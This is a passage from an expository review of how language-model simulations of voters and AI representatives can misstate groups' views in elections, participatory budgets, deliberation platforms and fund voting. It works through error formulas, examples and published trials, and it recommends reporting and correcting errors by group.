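Researchers can't infer a group's effective weight from its signed error on a single question. The error is λ(d − θ), which is zero whenever the group agrees with the default, even if the model ignores the group completely. Researchers would have to compare simulated and real support over many questions to see whether simulated support rises and falls with real support.

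How much models flatten group differences gives a rough idea of how large λ might be. If λ is the same for two groups, their gap amplification is 1 − λ. In the US surveys that Wang, Shan and Ku analyzed, the median gap amplification was 0.21. If an equal pull towards the default were the only cause, λ would be 0.79 on a typical question, so the default answer would get 79% of the weight.

### Random errors do not cancel

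A model might also make random mistakes, turning some people's yes into no and other people's no into yes. These errors cancel out only if the group is evenly split. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 members support a proposal and the model gets a random 10% of the members wrong. It turns about eight supporters into opponents and about two opponents into supporters, so simulated support falls to about 74%.

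If ε is the share of answers that the model flips, simulated support is

θ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ)ε = (1 − 2ε)θ + 2ε × 0.5.

If each answer is flipped at random with probability ε, the earlier formula applies with λ = 2ε and a default answer of 50%. The flips multiply a group's margin of support or opposition by 1 − 2ε, so a group with 30% of its answers flipped keeps only 40% of its margin.

For example, suppose group A is 60% of the voters and 45% of its members support a measure. Group B is the other 40%, and 65% of its members support it. The measure should pass with 53%. The table shows three ways of distributing the model's errors, each with an individual accuracy of 85%.

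| Flipped answers | Simulated support in A | Simulated support in B | Total | B's share of the groups' combined effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 65% | 53% | 40% |
| 5% in A, 30% in B | 45.5% | 56% | 49.7% | 23% |
| 15% in both | 46.5% | 60.5% | 52.1% | 40% |
| 25% in A, none in B | 47.5% | 65% | 54.5% | 57% |

The measure fails only when the errors fall mainly on group B. B's views haven't changed, but its simulated margin of support no longer outweighs the opposition in A. With A's support fixed at 45%, the measure needs 57.5% support in B to pass in reality, but almost 67% to pass in the simulation.

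The numbers are invented but plausible, since Qi and colleagues found group errors of 10 points or more alongside individual accuracy near 85%. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

A larger electorate makes the problem worse. With 1,000 voters, the measure fails about 63% of the time and passes the rest of the time because of chance variation in the flips. With 100,000 voters, it fails more than 99% of the time because the simulated total stays closer to 49.7%.

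Many noisy votes can lead to the right answer when all the voters are estimating the same thing. *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020), for example, treats each ballot as a noisy estimate of one correct committee and finds that voting can be robust to reasonable noise. Voters who want different things have no such common answer, so extra ballots from group A contain no information about what group B wants.

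The choice of voting rule can reduce the effect of some errors. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng et al., 2019) proves that in elections based on predicted preferences, the Borda count, which gives options points according to their place in each voter's ranking, is robust to prediction errors. Rules that always elect an option that beats every other by majority are not robust in the same sense. But with only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the measure in the example would still fail.

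### Exaggerated differences

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get overall support exactly right. Suppose it multiplies each group's distance from the overall average, P, by the same factor, κ. A group whose true support is θ then has simulated support of P + κ(θ − P). Groups above the average gain as many votes as groups below it lose, so overall support stays at P.

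In the example with groups A and B, a factor of 1.5 puts support at 41% in A and 71% in B. These figures are off by 4 and 6 points, but total support is still 53%, so a simple majority vote would give the right result.

A rule that requires a majority in each group might give the wrong result if a model exaggerates the difference between groups. If real support were 52% in group A and 70% in group B, the measure would pass in both. If the model widened that gap by half, to 48.4% and 75.4%, A would appear to reject a proposal that most of its members support.

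When a model exaggerates how far each group's views are from the real average, its overall estimate stays correct only if it exaggerates all those differences by the same factor. In Pew's simulated polls, the model overstated Trump's approval mainly among Republicans, which raised its estimate of his overall approval.

### Minorities within groups

A simulation can also leave out disagreement within a group, often because training rewards a single best guess. If the majority view is the same in every group, a majority vote still has the same winner. Proportional rules, which give minorities a share of the result, are more vulnerable to this error.

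Suppose 100 people elect a ten-seat council from two lists. Of the 60 people in one group, 42 prefer the first list and 18 the second. Of the 40 in the other group, 24 prefer the first list and 16 the second. The second list has 34 votes and should win three seats. If the model gives everyone the most common answer in their group, the first list wins all ten.

A minority can also lose its seat after a much smaller error, because many guarantees of proportional representation apply only to groups above a certain size. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for condensing many people's written opinions into a short list of statements. In separate requests, a language model predicts how much a person would agree with a statement and writes new statements that appeal to as many people as possible.

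Balanced justified representation is a standard of fairness for choosing a list of statements to represent a group. If five statements represent 100 people, each statement stands for 20 of them. The list violates the standard if 20 or more people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level, but all rate the statements that stand for them below that level. A minority of 24 people with the same view therefore has a claim to a statement. If the simulation wrongly counts five of them as supporters of the majority view, only 19 remain, which is too few for a claim.

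Fish and colleagues proved that their method always meets this standard if the model answers both kinds of request perfectly. They then tested how well GPT-4o could predict ratings of statements about abortion policy. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

These averages don't show whether the guarantee holds for a particular group. An average error of 0.93 could mean that predictions are off by about a point for everyone. It could also mean, in the extreme case, that they are perfect for 80 people and off by 4.65 points for the other 20, who are just numerous enough to deserve a statement.

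Some direct evidence suggests that the method worked in this case. A new sample of 100 US residents rated the five statements, and 84 said that the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Fish and colleagues also looked for violations using five alternative statements. The largest group with a complaint had five members, well short of 20, who preferred a statement in favor of banning abortion in all cases. These results are encouraging, but they cover one topic and only a few alternatives.

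Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are off by at most β, and its estimates of people's ratings when it writes a statement are off by at most δ. A group with a claim to a statement it would rate at some level may then receive statements that its members rate up to 2β + δ lower.

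The prediction error counts twice because the method can underestimate a group's support for a good statement and overestimate its support for the statement the group receives. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no method using such predictions can guarantee a smaller loss.

On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of two points means that people entitled to a statement they would rate 6 might all receive one they rate 2. With an error of three points, the guarantee rules nothing out, because it allows a drop of at least five points, the largest possible on this scale. The error bound β must hold for every person and every statement, so good predictions for most people cannot make up for bad ones about a single group.

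This is a worst case. When Boehmer and colleagues added random errors in a simulation, the results were much better than the guarantee required. But an error that affects a whole group in the same direction is more harmful than random noise. Their method also outperformed four simpler ones on drug reviews and on proposals for improving an American city, but GPT-4o rated the results in place of the people concerned, so the comparison would miss any bias shared by both uses of the model. The paper lists biased predictions as a risk.

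By contrast, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that voting methods designed to be fair were more resilient to AI biases and inconsistencies than other methods. Both results can be true, because a rule that spreads the outcome over many options limits the damage from one wrong winner but can protect only those minorities that still appear in the simulated votes.

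Deliberation depends on minorities in a different way, because one person can change the discussion by raising an argument nobody else has thought of. If 20% of a population hold a certain view, a random panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% of simulated people hold it, the chance falls to 23%. Even if the panel includes such a person, a mediating model that disregards outlying comments might leave their argument out of the final statement.

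### When people choose how much to reveal

One remedy is for people to tell their AI representatives more about themselves. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) uses game theory to study how much two people would reveal if doing so took effort. Each person's preference is a point on a line. The representative's expected position is a weighted average of that preference and the language model's default, and the decision is the average of the two representatives' positions.

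This is the same as the formula for effective weight, except that Chen, Huang and Luo use λ for the weight on the person's own preference. This weight increases as the person reveals more. Chen, Huang and Luo assume that revealing everything is infinitely burdensome, so nobody in their model does.

People whose preferences lie on the same side of the default tend to rely on each other's efforts, while people on opposite sides compete and reveal more. The table uses the illustrative effort and learning functions from Chen, Huang and Luo, with the default at 0.

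| Preferences | Weight on each person's own preference | Decision if they took part directly | Decision through representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.81 and 0 | 2 | 1.22 |

Two people who agree completely end up with a decision neither wants, because each leaves some of the work to the other. In the last row, the person at 1 reveals nothing and gets a decision closer to their preference than direct participation would have given. The person at 3 makes all the effort and still does worse.

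In a large electorate, people would have much less incentive to reveal anything, because one person's effort would hardly move the average. With the same functions, 1,000 people, and no preference more than 3 from the default, nobody would reveal anything and the decision would be the default. This is an extreme case, since real representatives would probably start with some information about each person.

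Chen, Huang and Luo assume that revealing information is equally hard for everyone, but they note that the difficulty depends on people's skill with AI and their worries about privacy. The views of a group that is less comfortable sharing personal details with a model could carry less weight for that reason alone.

### Why the change is hard to notice

In the example with groups A and B, every person still has one ballot, and group B still casts 40% of them, so counting the ballots would not reveal a problem. But the result is the same as if each ballot from A counted for 0.9 of a vote, each ballot from B counted for 0.4, and the rest of each vote were split evenly between yes and no.

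The usual summary figures also look reassuring, with individual accuracy at 85% and the total off by 3.3 points, about the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. A voter may find that their own ballot is wrong, but they can't tell from it whether 5% or 30% of their group's ballots are wrong. To find the difference, someone has to collect real answers from both groups and compare error rates.

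### Testing the assumptions

The default answer may happen to favor the group that the model simulates badly. For the groups with shares of 70% and 30% and λ of 0.1 and 0.5, suppose that 40% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one support a proposal. Real support is 52%. If the default answer is 90% in favor, simulated support is 57%, so the proposal that the smaller group favors passes by a wider margin than it should.

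The group has got the result it wanted by luck, and has no more influence than before. If its real support for the proposal fell to 50%, only 43% of the population would support it, but the proposal would still pass in the simulation with 52.5%. A group in this position can get its way for years and not discover how little its views count until those views change.

The calculation also assumes that the model pulls every group towards the same default, but it may pull each group towards a different stereotype. The effective weights would stay the same, but the weight each group loses would go to its stereotype instead of a shared default. If that stereotype comes from what outsiders write about the group, then outsiders' beliefs determine part of the group's vote.

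The value of λ probably also varies between questions. Models reproduce differences in people's savings and debts much better than differences in their attitudes, so a group could have nearly its full weight in a decision about one subject and almost none in another. If a model gets the direction of a group's views wrong, λ can exceed 1. The group's effective weight is then negative, so stronger support among its real members lowers the simulated total.

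Views can also change after a model's training data end, as Republicans' approval of Trump did in Pew's surveys. The simulated approval did not follow, so the change had zero weight, even though the simulation had exaggerated the group's support. A fixed λ describes how well a model follows differences between questions, and it may be of little use for measuring how well the model follows changes over time.

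The formula works best for averages of probabilities. If each simulated person instead gives the more probable answer, a change in probability from 49% to 51% can flip every vote in a group. For a group with 40% of the voters, that would move the total by 40 percentage points. Qi and colleagues prove a related result about combining models. If several models each estimate a group's support to within a certain error, averaging their probabilities, unlike taking a majority vote, guarantees that the combined estimate stays within that error.

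If λ and d were known for each group, it would be possible to undo the distortion by solving the formula for real support:

θ = (simulated support − λd) ÷ (1 − λ).

For group B, where 30% of simulated answers are flipped, correcting for the flips turns 56% back into 65%. But the correction also multiplies any error in the simulated figure by 2.5. If researchers estimated the flip rate at 25% instead of 30%, the corrected figure would be 62%. Estimating the rate reliably requires real answers from the group to similar questions.

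## Trials of simulated electorates and AI representatives

Qi and colleagues compared simulated votes with the real votes of 10,912 respondents to the American National Election Studies, who had voted for one of the two main candidates in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 US presidential election. Each persona prompt included the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. It left out the person's party, because including it would have made the task much easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama-3.1-8B then named the candidate that person would vote for.

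The table shows the 2020 results. Group errors are in percentage points of the Democratic share, and a minus sign means the simulated group was too Republican.

| 2020 election | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Error, all voters | −3.1 | +1.4 |
| Error, men | −10.6 | −2.7 |
| Error, women | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| Error, people with at most a high school education | −10.8 | −6.3 |
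| Error, Native American voters | +13.5 | +13.6 |
| Error, Black voters | within 1 point | within 1 point |

Claude's total looks acceptable partly because its errors for men and women were in opposite directions. The real difference between men and women was about 5.5 points, but in Claude's simulation it was almost 20.

The largest error in the table, 13.5 points for Native Americans, is also the least certain, because it amounts to 12 people out of only 89 respondents. If accuracy in this group was about 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 21 points, so the error is probably real but could be half as large as it looks. Because Native Americans were 1.7% of the sample, the error moved the election total by only about 0.2 points, compared with about 5 points for the error among men.

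The errors by gender and education are also better established because they recurred. Both models overstated Republican support among men and among people with at most a high school education in all three elections. The errors for racial groups changed from one election to the next, and in 2016 Claude had no statistically significant error for any of them. But the models repeatedly understated Democratic support in two subgroups, Hispanic men and less educated Hispanic voters, by 15 to 22 points.

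### Which facts to put in the prompt

To find out where the errors came from, Qi and colleagues first gave the models a single fact about each voter. Given only a person's gender, race or education, Claude named the same candidate in all 20 attempts for each group. This turned the small gender gap into a 100-point gap, about 18 times the real size. Adding the rest of the profile reduced the gender gap to 3.6 times the real size.

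The researchers then gave the models everything except one fact. The table shows how the error changed for the groups which that fact defines.

| Fact left out | Error measured, in points | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Largest error for a gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| Education | Largest error for an education group | 10.9 → 3.9 | 6.3 → 7.2 |
| Race | Average error across racial groups | 4.3 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

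All of these changes were statistically significant except Llama's for education. None of the omissions significantly reduced individual accuracy.

A label improves accuracy when it adds information that the other facts lack and the model doesn't exaggerate its effect too much. Gender adds little to a profile that already includes ideology, so its main effect on Claude was to introduce a stereotype. Race adds much more, and without it Claude had to guess how Black respondents voted from facts such as their age and ideology. It understated their Democratic support by 18.5 points, its largest error for any racial group. When race was included, the largest error was 12.4 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

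When gender was left out of the prompt, Claude's gap amplification fell to 1.3, but its errors for men and women averaged 5.4 points. Both figures can be right only if the two errors ran in the same direction and so no longer cancelled in the total. The error in the total must therefore have risen from about 3 points to about 5, an increase the table doesn't show. Leaving gender out is better for studying the gender gap, but keeping it in might be better for estimating the total vote.

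### Asking again, and asking for fairness

Asking a model about each voter several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors if the errors are independent. If each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of five would be wrong for only 2.7% of voters, and all five answers would agree for about 44%.

Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The models repeated the same mistakes about the same people, so using five answers instead of one raised Claude's accuracy for 2020 only from 84.7% to 84.8%.

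Averaging the answers for each person instead of taking the majority changed group errors by at most 1.5 points. Taking one answer per person can widen gaps between groups, but that doesn't explain the exaggerated gender gap, because the models' answers for the same person rarely varied.

Qi and colleagues also asked the models to be fair, telling them to consider individual factors such as ideology and not to under-represent the voting preferences of the person's racial or ethnic community. The table shows Claude's largest error for any racial group.

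| Election | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.1 points | 14.0 points |
| 2016 | 7.1 points | 16.7 points |
| 2020 | 12.4 points | 25.8 points |

The increases in 2012 and 2020 were statistically significant. In 2020 the error was again largest for Native Americans, whom Claude had simulated as too Democratic even before the instruction. Telling a model not to under-represent a community's preferences rests on the assumptions that the community has a shared preference and that the model gives it too little weight. Claude already gave this group's supposed preference too much weight, and the instruction made it give more. Its accuracy on individuals hardly changed (84.7% before, 85.0% after), so anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the increase in error.

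By contrast, Llama's largest racial error fell in all three elections, though the declines were not statistically significant. A longer prompt that separated the individual facts from the question of community representation reduced Llama's total error from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 in 2016. It did so mainly by shifting every group toward the Democrats, and men remained 5 to 8 points too Republican.

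The researchers also changed Llama's internal activity directly by adding a pattern that distinguished White voters' profiles from those of other racial groups. The pattern carried information about voters' identity but not about which voters the model had misjudged. Adding it moved nearly every simulated voter towards the Democratic candidate and raised the total error from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

These tests cover two models and one series of surveys. The models' training text may also have included the published results of past elections, so a model could partly be recalling how each group voted. It could not recall the results of a future election, so its forecast errors could be larger.

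### When collective results are more robust

A study that shares two authors with this one, *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It simulated voters in US elections and in the Swiss city of Aarau's participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, 1,703 residents voted in 2023 on 33 projects, with 50,000 Swiss francs to spend.

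Majumdar and colleagues gave six language models each voter's demographic details, political interests and views on different kinds of projects, where the data included them. They then scored how well each model's choices agreed with the voter's, comparing the options two at a time. Agreement averaged 84.5% for the two-candidate US elections but was much lower for the more complicated ballots in Aarau, at 28.0% for a trial ballot and 5.7% for the actual one.

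The winning projects chosen by simulated and real voters agreed much better. The standard method funds the most popular projects in turn until the money runs out. Equal shares, the method that Aarau used, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. With equal shares and another proportional method, agreement on the winners averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than with the standard method. Proportional methods tend to choose more winners, which makes agreement easier, but equal shares kept a 22.8% advantage when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

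Equal shares can tolerate some simulation errors. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 100,000 francs, so each controls 1,000. Thirty of them want a garden that costs 20,000 and support nothing else. If a simulation wrongly predicts that eight of them oppose it, the other 22 can still pay for the garden. If it makes that error for 12 of them, the remaining 18 control only 18,000 francs and cannot pay for it.

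The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. Random mistakes about individuals can partly cancel, and a voting method can produce the same outcome despite the errors that remain. Mistakes that affect most of a group in the same direction can add up to enough to change the outcome. Qi and colleagues also measured vote shares, which change with every net error, while a list of winning projects changes only when a project crosses a threshold.

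Agreement between human and simulated elections on the winners is weak evidence that the simulated voters represented anyone well. In Aarau, 84% of the winners under the method of equal shares stayed the same when 80% of voters were absent. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need little support and tend to win regardless of who votes. Some of the agreement between human and simulated elections must come from this stability rather than from accurate ballots.

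They also tested whether AI representatives could stand in for people who don't vote. Using survey answers, they identified voters who seemed likely to abstain in future because they had low political engagement, poor digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed some of these voters' ballots, had a language model vote in their place, and measured how closely the outcome matched the original result. Under the equal shares voting rule, representing three quarters of the less engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than representing randomly chosen voters did.

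All of these "abstainers" had voted, so the researchers could check the results. People who never vote may have different views, and they leave no ballots to check the models' predictions against. To isolate the models' contribution, one could fill the missing ballots at random and see how much agreement that restores.

### Adding simulated people to a small sample

AI representatives could also add to a sample of real people instead of replacing it. Gudiño-Rosero studied this in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Augmented democracy is the idea that software could help people take part in many more decisions than they have time for. The chapter on this draws on a 2024 study with Grandi and Hidalgo, so its models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, are old.

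The data came from a website where 267 people chose between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained each model further on the choices of half the participants, then had it predict the choices of the other half from their demographic and political details. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, and three others about 70%.

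The researchers compared the language models' predictions with a simple rule that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where party loyalty can't predict the choice. The models had therefore learned more about participants' preferences than which political side they were on.

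All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one. These gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so unequal numbers in this last stage of training can't fully explain the gaps.

The researchers then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the preferences of all 267 people. They calculated each proposal's win rate, which is how often participants chose it when it appeared in a pair. They compared the full group's win rates with the small sample's using R², the square of the correlation, which is 100% when the two sets of win rates fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of around 30%. Adding simulated choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised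 it to around 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points.

Simulation helped most where there were few real answers. But R² can't detect every error. Suppose three proposals have real win rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the simulation puts them at 45%, 50% and 55%. R² is 100%, although the simulated differences between proposals are only a quarter as large as the real ones. Because the 267 participants included more liberals than conservatives, a model that represents liberals better also has an advantage in reproducing the overall result.

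### A simulated election with 330,000 voters

Larger simulations reduce sampling noise but do not correct a model's own errors. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran ElectionSim, a simulation of US elections, for the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. They used about 330,000 simulated voters, one for every thousand real ones, built from real social media users. Each simulated voter had a state, five demographic traits and some recent posts. The model SII-Decision-27B estimated the probability that each one would choose Harris, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by state.

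The new version of the simulation picked the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia). The original version, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote out each vote, picked 46. But the new version's errors in vote shares were about twice as large. It could still pick the winners because the average only has to fall on the right side of 50%, and most states are not close.

The simulation got four states wrong, predicting Harris in each when Trump won. This alone is weak evidence of a lean toward Harris, because four misses would all fall on the same side one time in eight by chance, and Trump won all seven of the main swing states, where mistakes are easiest to make. The vote shares are stronger evidence, because SII-Decision-27B, the original version and two preliminary runs with another model all overstated Harris's support, by an average of two to six points.

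With 330,000 voters, the national margin of sampling error would be about 0.2 points, so sampling error can't explain this lean. In one preliminary run, simulated liberal Republicans switched to Harris about twice as often as simulated conservative Democrats switched to Trump, which may account for some of it.

The direction of the lean varies between simulations. Claude made the 2020 electorate too Republican in the study by Qi and colleagues, and the digital twins in Pew's polls overstated approval of Trump. Correcting every simulated election by a fixed number of points towards the Republicans would therefore be a mistake.

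### Representatives that people can use

The tests so far took place after the real votes, without the knowledge of the people whose votes the models predicted. Habermolt, a public website, lets people create AI representatives for live discussions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's first 140 deliberations, which involved 159 representatives and 2,404 written opinions.

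A representative interviews its user and stores notes on the user's views. It then regularly checks for new discussions and, without asking the user, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. In each discussion it writes an opinion, can propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements others have proposed. A voting rule picks the winner from all the rankings, and the site recalculates the result whenever a ranking changes.

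The users chose to take part and are not a representative sample of any public. The main analysis by Low and colleagues doesn't compare the representatives' opinions with the users' own views by demographic group, so it can't show whose views were represented most accurately. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, which is an indirect sign that individual views were being lost. Their average similarity in meaning to others in the same discussion was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a measure with a maximum of 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same phrase.

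Opinions based on longer stored notes about the user were slightly more like the others. Low and colleagues think that the model's default answer may be replacing what it knows about the user, but they can't rule out other explanations. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may hold more varied views.

Users can edit or withdraw anything their representative has written, including its notes and rankings. A weekly email shows them the recent action that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may not have read their representative's opinions. A correction affects only what the representative does next, so users have to find and fix earlier opinions one at a time.

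The researchers also compared ways of producing the final statement, using two language models to judge how well each statement fitted the representatives' profiles. In decisive comparisons with a simple summary of all opinions, one judge chose Habermolt's statement 62% of the time and the other chose it 93% of the time. The users did not rate the statement, so this test would not catch errors in the profiles.

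Other projects do not make decisions. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a teaching tool from interviews with 90 people in the United States. Students write a policy, see a prediction of how many interviewees would support it, and listen to clips of interviewees explaining their experiences. In a trial with 44 students, the full version improved students' own ratings of how well they understood other perspectives. The predictions matched the interviewees' real votes 82% of the time on average, but the interviewees voted on only two policies. They did not vote on the students' revised policies, so the predictions for those could not be checked.

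Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a use with real consequences. Mutual funds hold shares for many small investors and usually vote on company matters without asking them. When the fund manager Vanguard offered investors a choice of voting policies in a pilot, only 2% took part. Under the proposal, an AI representative would estimate the probability that each investor supports a measure. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighting each by the investor's share of the fund:

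fund's support = Σ (investor's share of the fund × probability of support).

This proposal has not yet been tried. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the representatives may be less accurate for some groups. Weighting votes by money invested makes this problem harder to measure. A model could misjudge most small investors without changing the fund's vote much, or get the vote wrong by misjudging only a few large ones.

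### Demonstrated harm and projected harm

The table compares the trials by what they can show about unequal representation.

| Study | Real views for comparison | Results by group | Could people correct the simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Reported votes in three US elections | Race, gender, age and education | No |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Ballots and surveys in Aarau; US votes | Types of likely abstainer | No |
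| Gudiño-Rosero | Choices of 267 people in Brazil | Ideology, age, education and sex | No |
| Duan and colleagues | 2024 results by state | State | No |
| Low and colleagues | None, apart from users' own corrections | None in the main analysis | Yes |

In tests, simulated electorates have misstated a group's vote by ten points or more, sometimes despite good overall accuracy, and a well-meant instruction can make this error worse. Simulations have also predicted the wrong winner. None of these studies reports that AI representatives changed the outcome of a binding decision.

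Harm to real decisions is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one if organizations use the same models in the same way. Low and colleagues warn that AI representatives could distort results without the people affected ever noticing, while giving the impression that many people took part. Majumdar and colleagues worry about simulated opinion polls, because polls can influence how people vote. Fulay and colleagues warn that people who hand over their decisions may lose interest in the issues and become less able to judge them. Testing this last concern would require following users for years.

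Existing arrangements also represent some people poorly. People who don't vote have no influence on the result, and a fund manager who votes for millions of investors knows little about what each of them wants. An inaccurate AI representative could still be an improvement for these people, but only if its errors are smaller than those of the present arrangement. The Aarau experiment is useful because it compares the two directly, although its absent voters were not real abstainers.

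### Reporting errors by group

Qi and colleagues recommend that studies of simulated electorates report each group's error and size alongside overall accuracy. Their results suggest that these studies should also report the direction of each error. The studies should include the total as well, since leaving gender out of Claude's prompt reduced the largest gender error but made the total worse. Researchers should repeat the test for each new model, prompt and election, because the racial groups with the largest errors kept changing.

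Such a test doesn't need an enormous sample if researchers compare each simulated answer with the same person's real one. With a yes/no question and individual accuracy of 85%, about 110 people from a group give an 80% chance of detecting a signed group error of 10 points. Detecting an error of 5 points takes about 460 people, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 1,300. A national survey of 1,000 people will therefore reveal a large error for men or women, but not for a group that makes up 2% of the population. Researchers would have to recruit extra people from small groups.

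### Correcting the totals with real answers

Once researchers have real answers from part of a group, they can also use them to correct the simulation, an approach that Krsteski and colleagues studied in 2026. The basic calculation is

corrected share = simulated share of the whole group + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the real sample,

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If the real sample is random, the errors in the simulation cancel on average, whatever caused them. The researchers don't need to know the default answer or how strongly it pulls on the group.

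Each group needs its own correction. Adding 3.1 points to everyone in Claude's 2020 simulation would have fixed the total, but the simulated men would still have been 7.5 points too Republican and the simulated women 6.6 points too Democratic.

How much the simulation helps depends on its accuracy. Suppose researchers ask 200 real people from a large, evenly divided group. Without a simulation, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 3.5 points. If they add a simulation with 85% individual accuracy and a signed group error of 10.6 points, like Claude's for men, the standard error of the corrected share is 2.6 points, the same as if they had asked roughly 360 people without a simulation.

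With 65% accuracy and no signed error, the standard error rises to 4.2 points, so the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulation. For an evenly divided group, the simulation breaks even at about 75% accuracy. Researchers can avoid the loss by giving the simulated answers less weight, but then the simulation saves them little. The groups that a model simulates worst therefore gain the least from simulation and need the most real respondents.

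This differs from the Brazilian study, which trained the models on the real answers and then added simulated ones. Training can improve the predictions, but researchers can measure the remaining error only by testing the model on real answers held back from training.

The correction also applies only to totals. It doesn't identify which ballots are wrong, so it can't help someone whose AI representative has voted against their wishes.

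### Review by the people represented

People need to review the mistakes an AI representative makes about them. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives tell investors about each vote, explain the reasons for it, and let them correct misunderstandings or change their preferences. They also propose testing the predictions against investors' real votes.

Habermolt shows that giving people the right to correct their AI representatives may have little effect. If people correct a random tenth of their representatives' mistakes, a group error of 10 points falls only to 9. People with more time or confidence with technology may also correct more mistakes, which would improve their representation and widen the gap between them and others.

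Low and colleagues suggest asking users for corrections while they are already using the site, and alerting them sooner when the risk of a mistake is high. They also suggest asking whether the representative got the user's views wrong or the user has changed their mind. If the representative was wrong, the site could look for the same mistake in earlier discussions. To do that, it would have to record which of its notes led to which opinions, but it currently keeps the notes as a single block of text.

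Interviewing people about a topic before their AI representative joins the discussion may work better than asking them afterwards to check the opinions it expressed. But interviews take more of people's time, which AI representatives are supposed to save.
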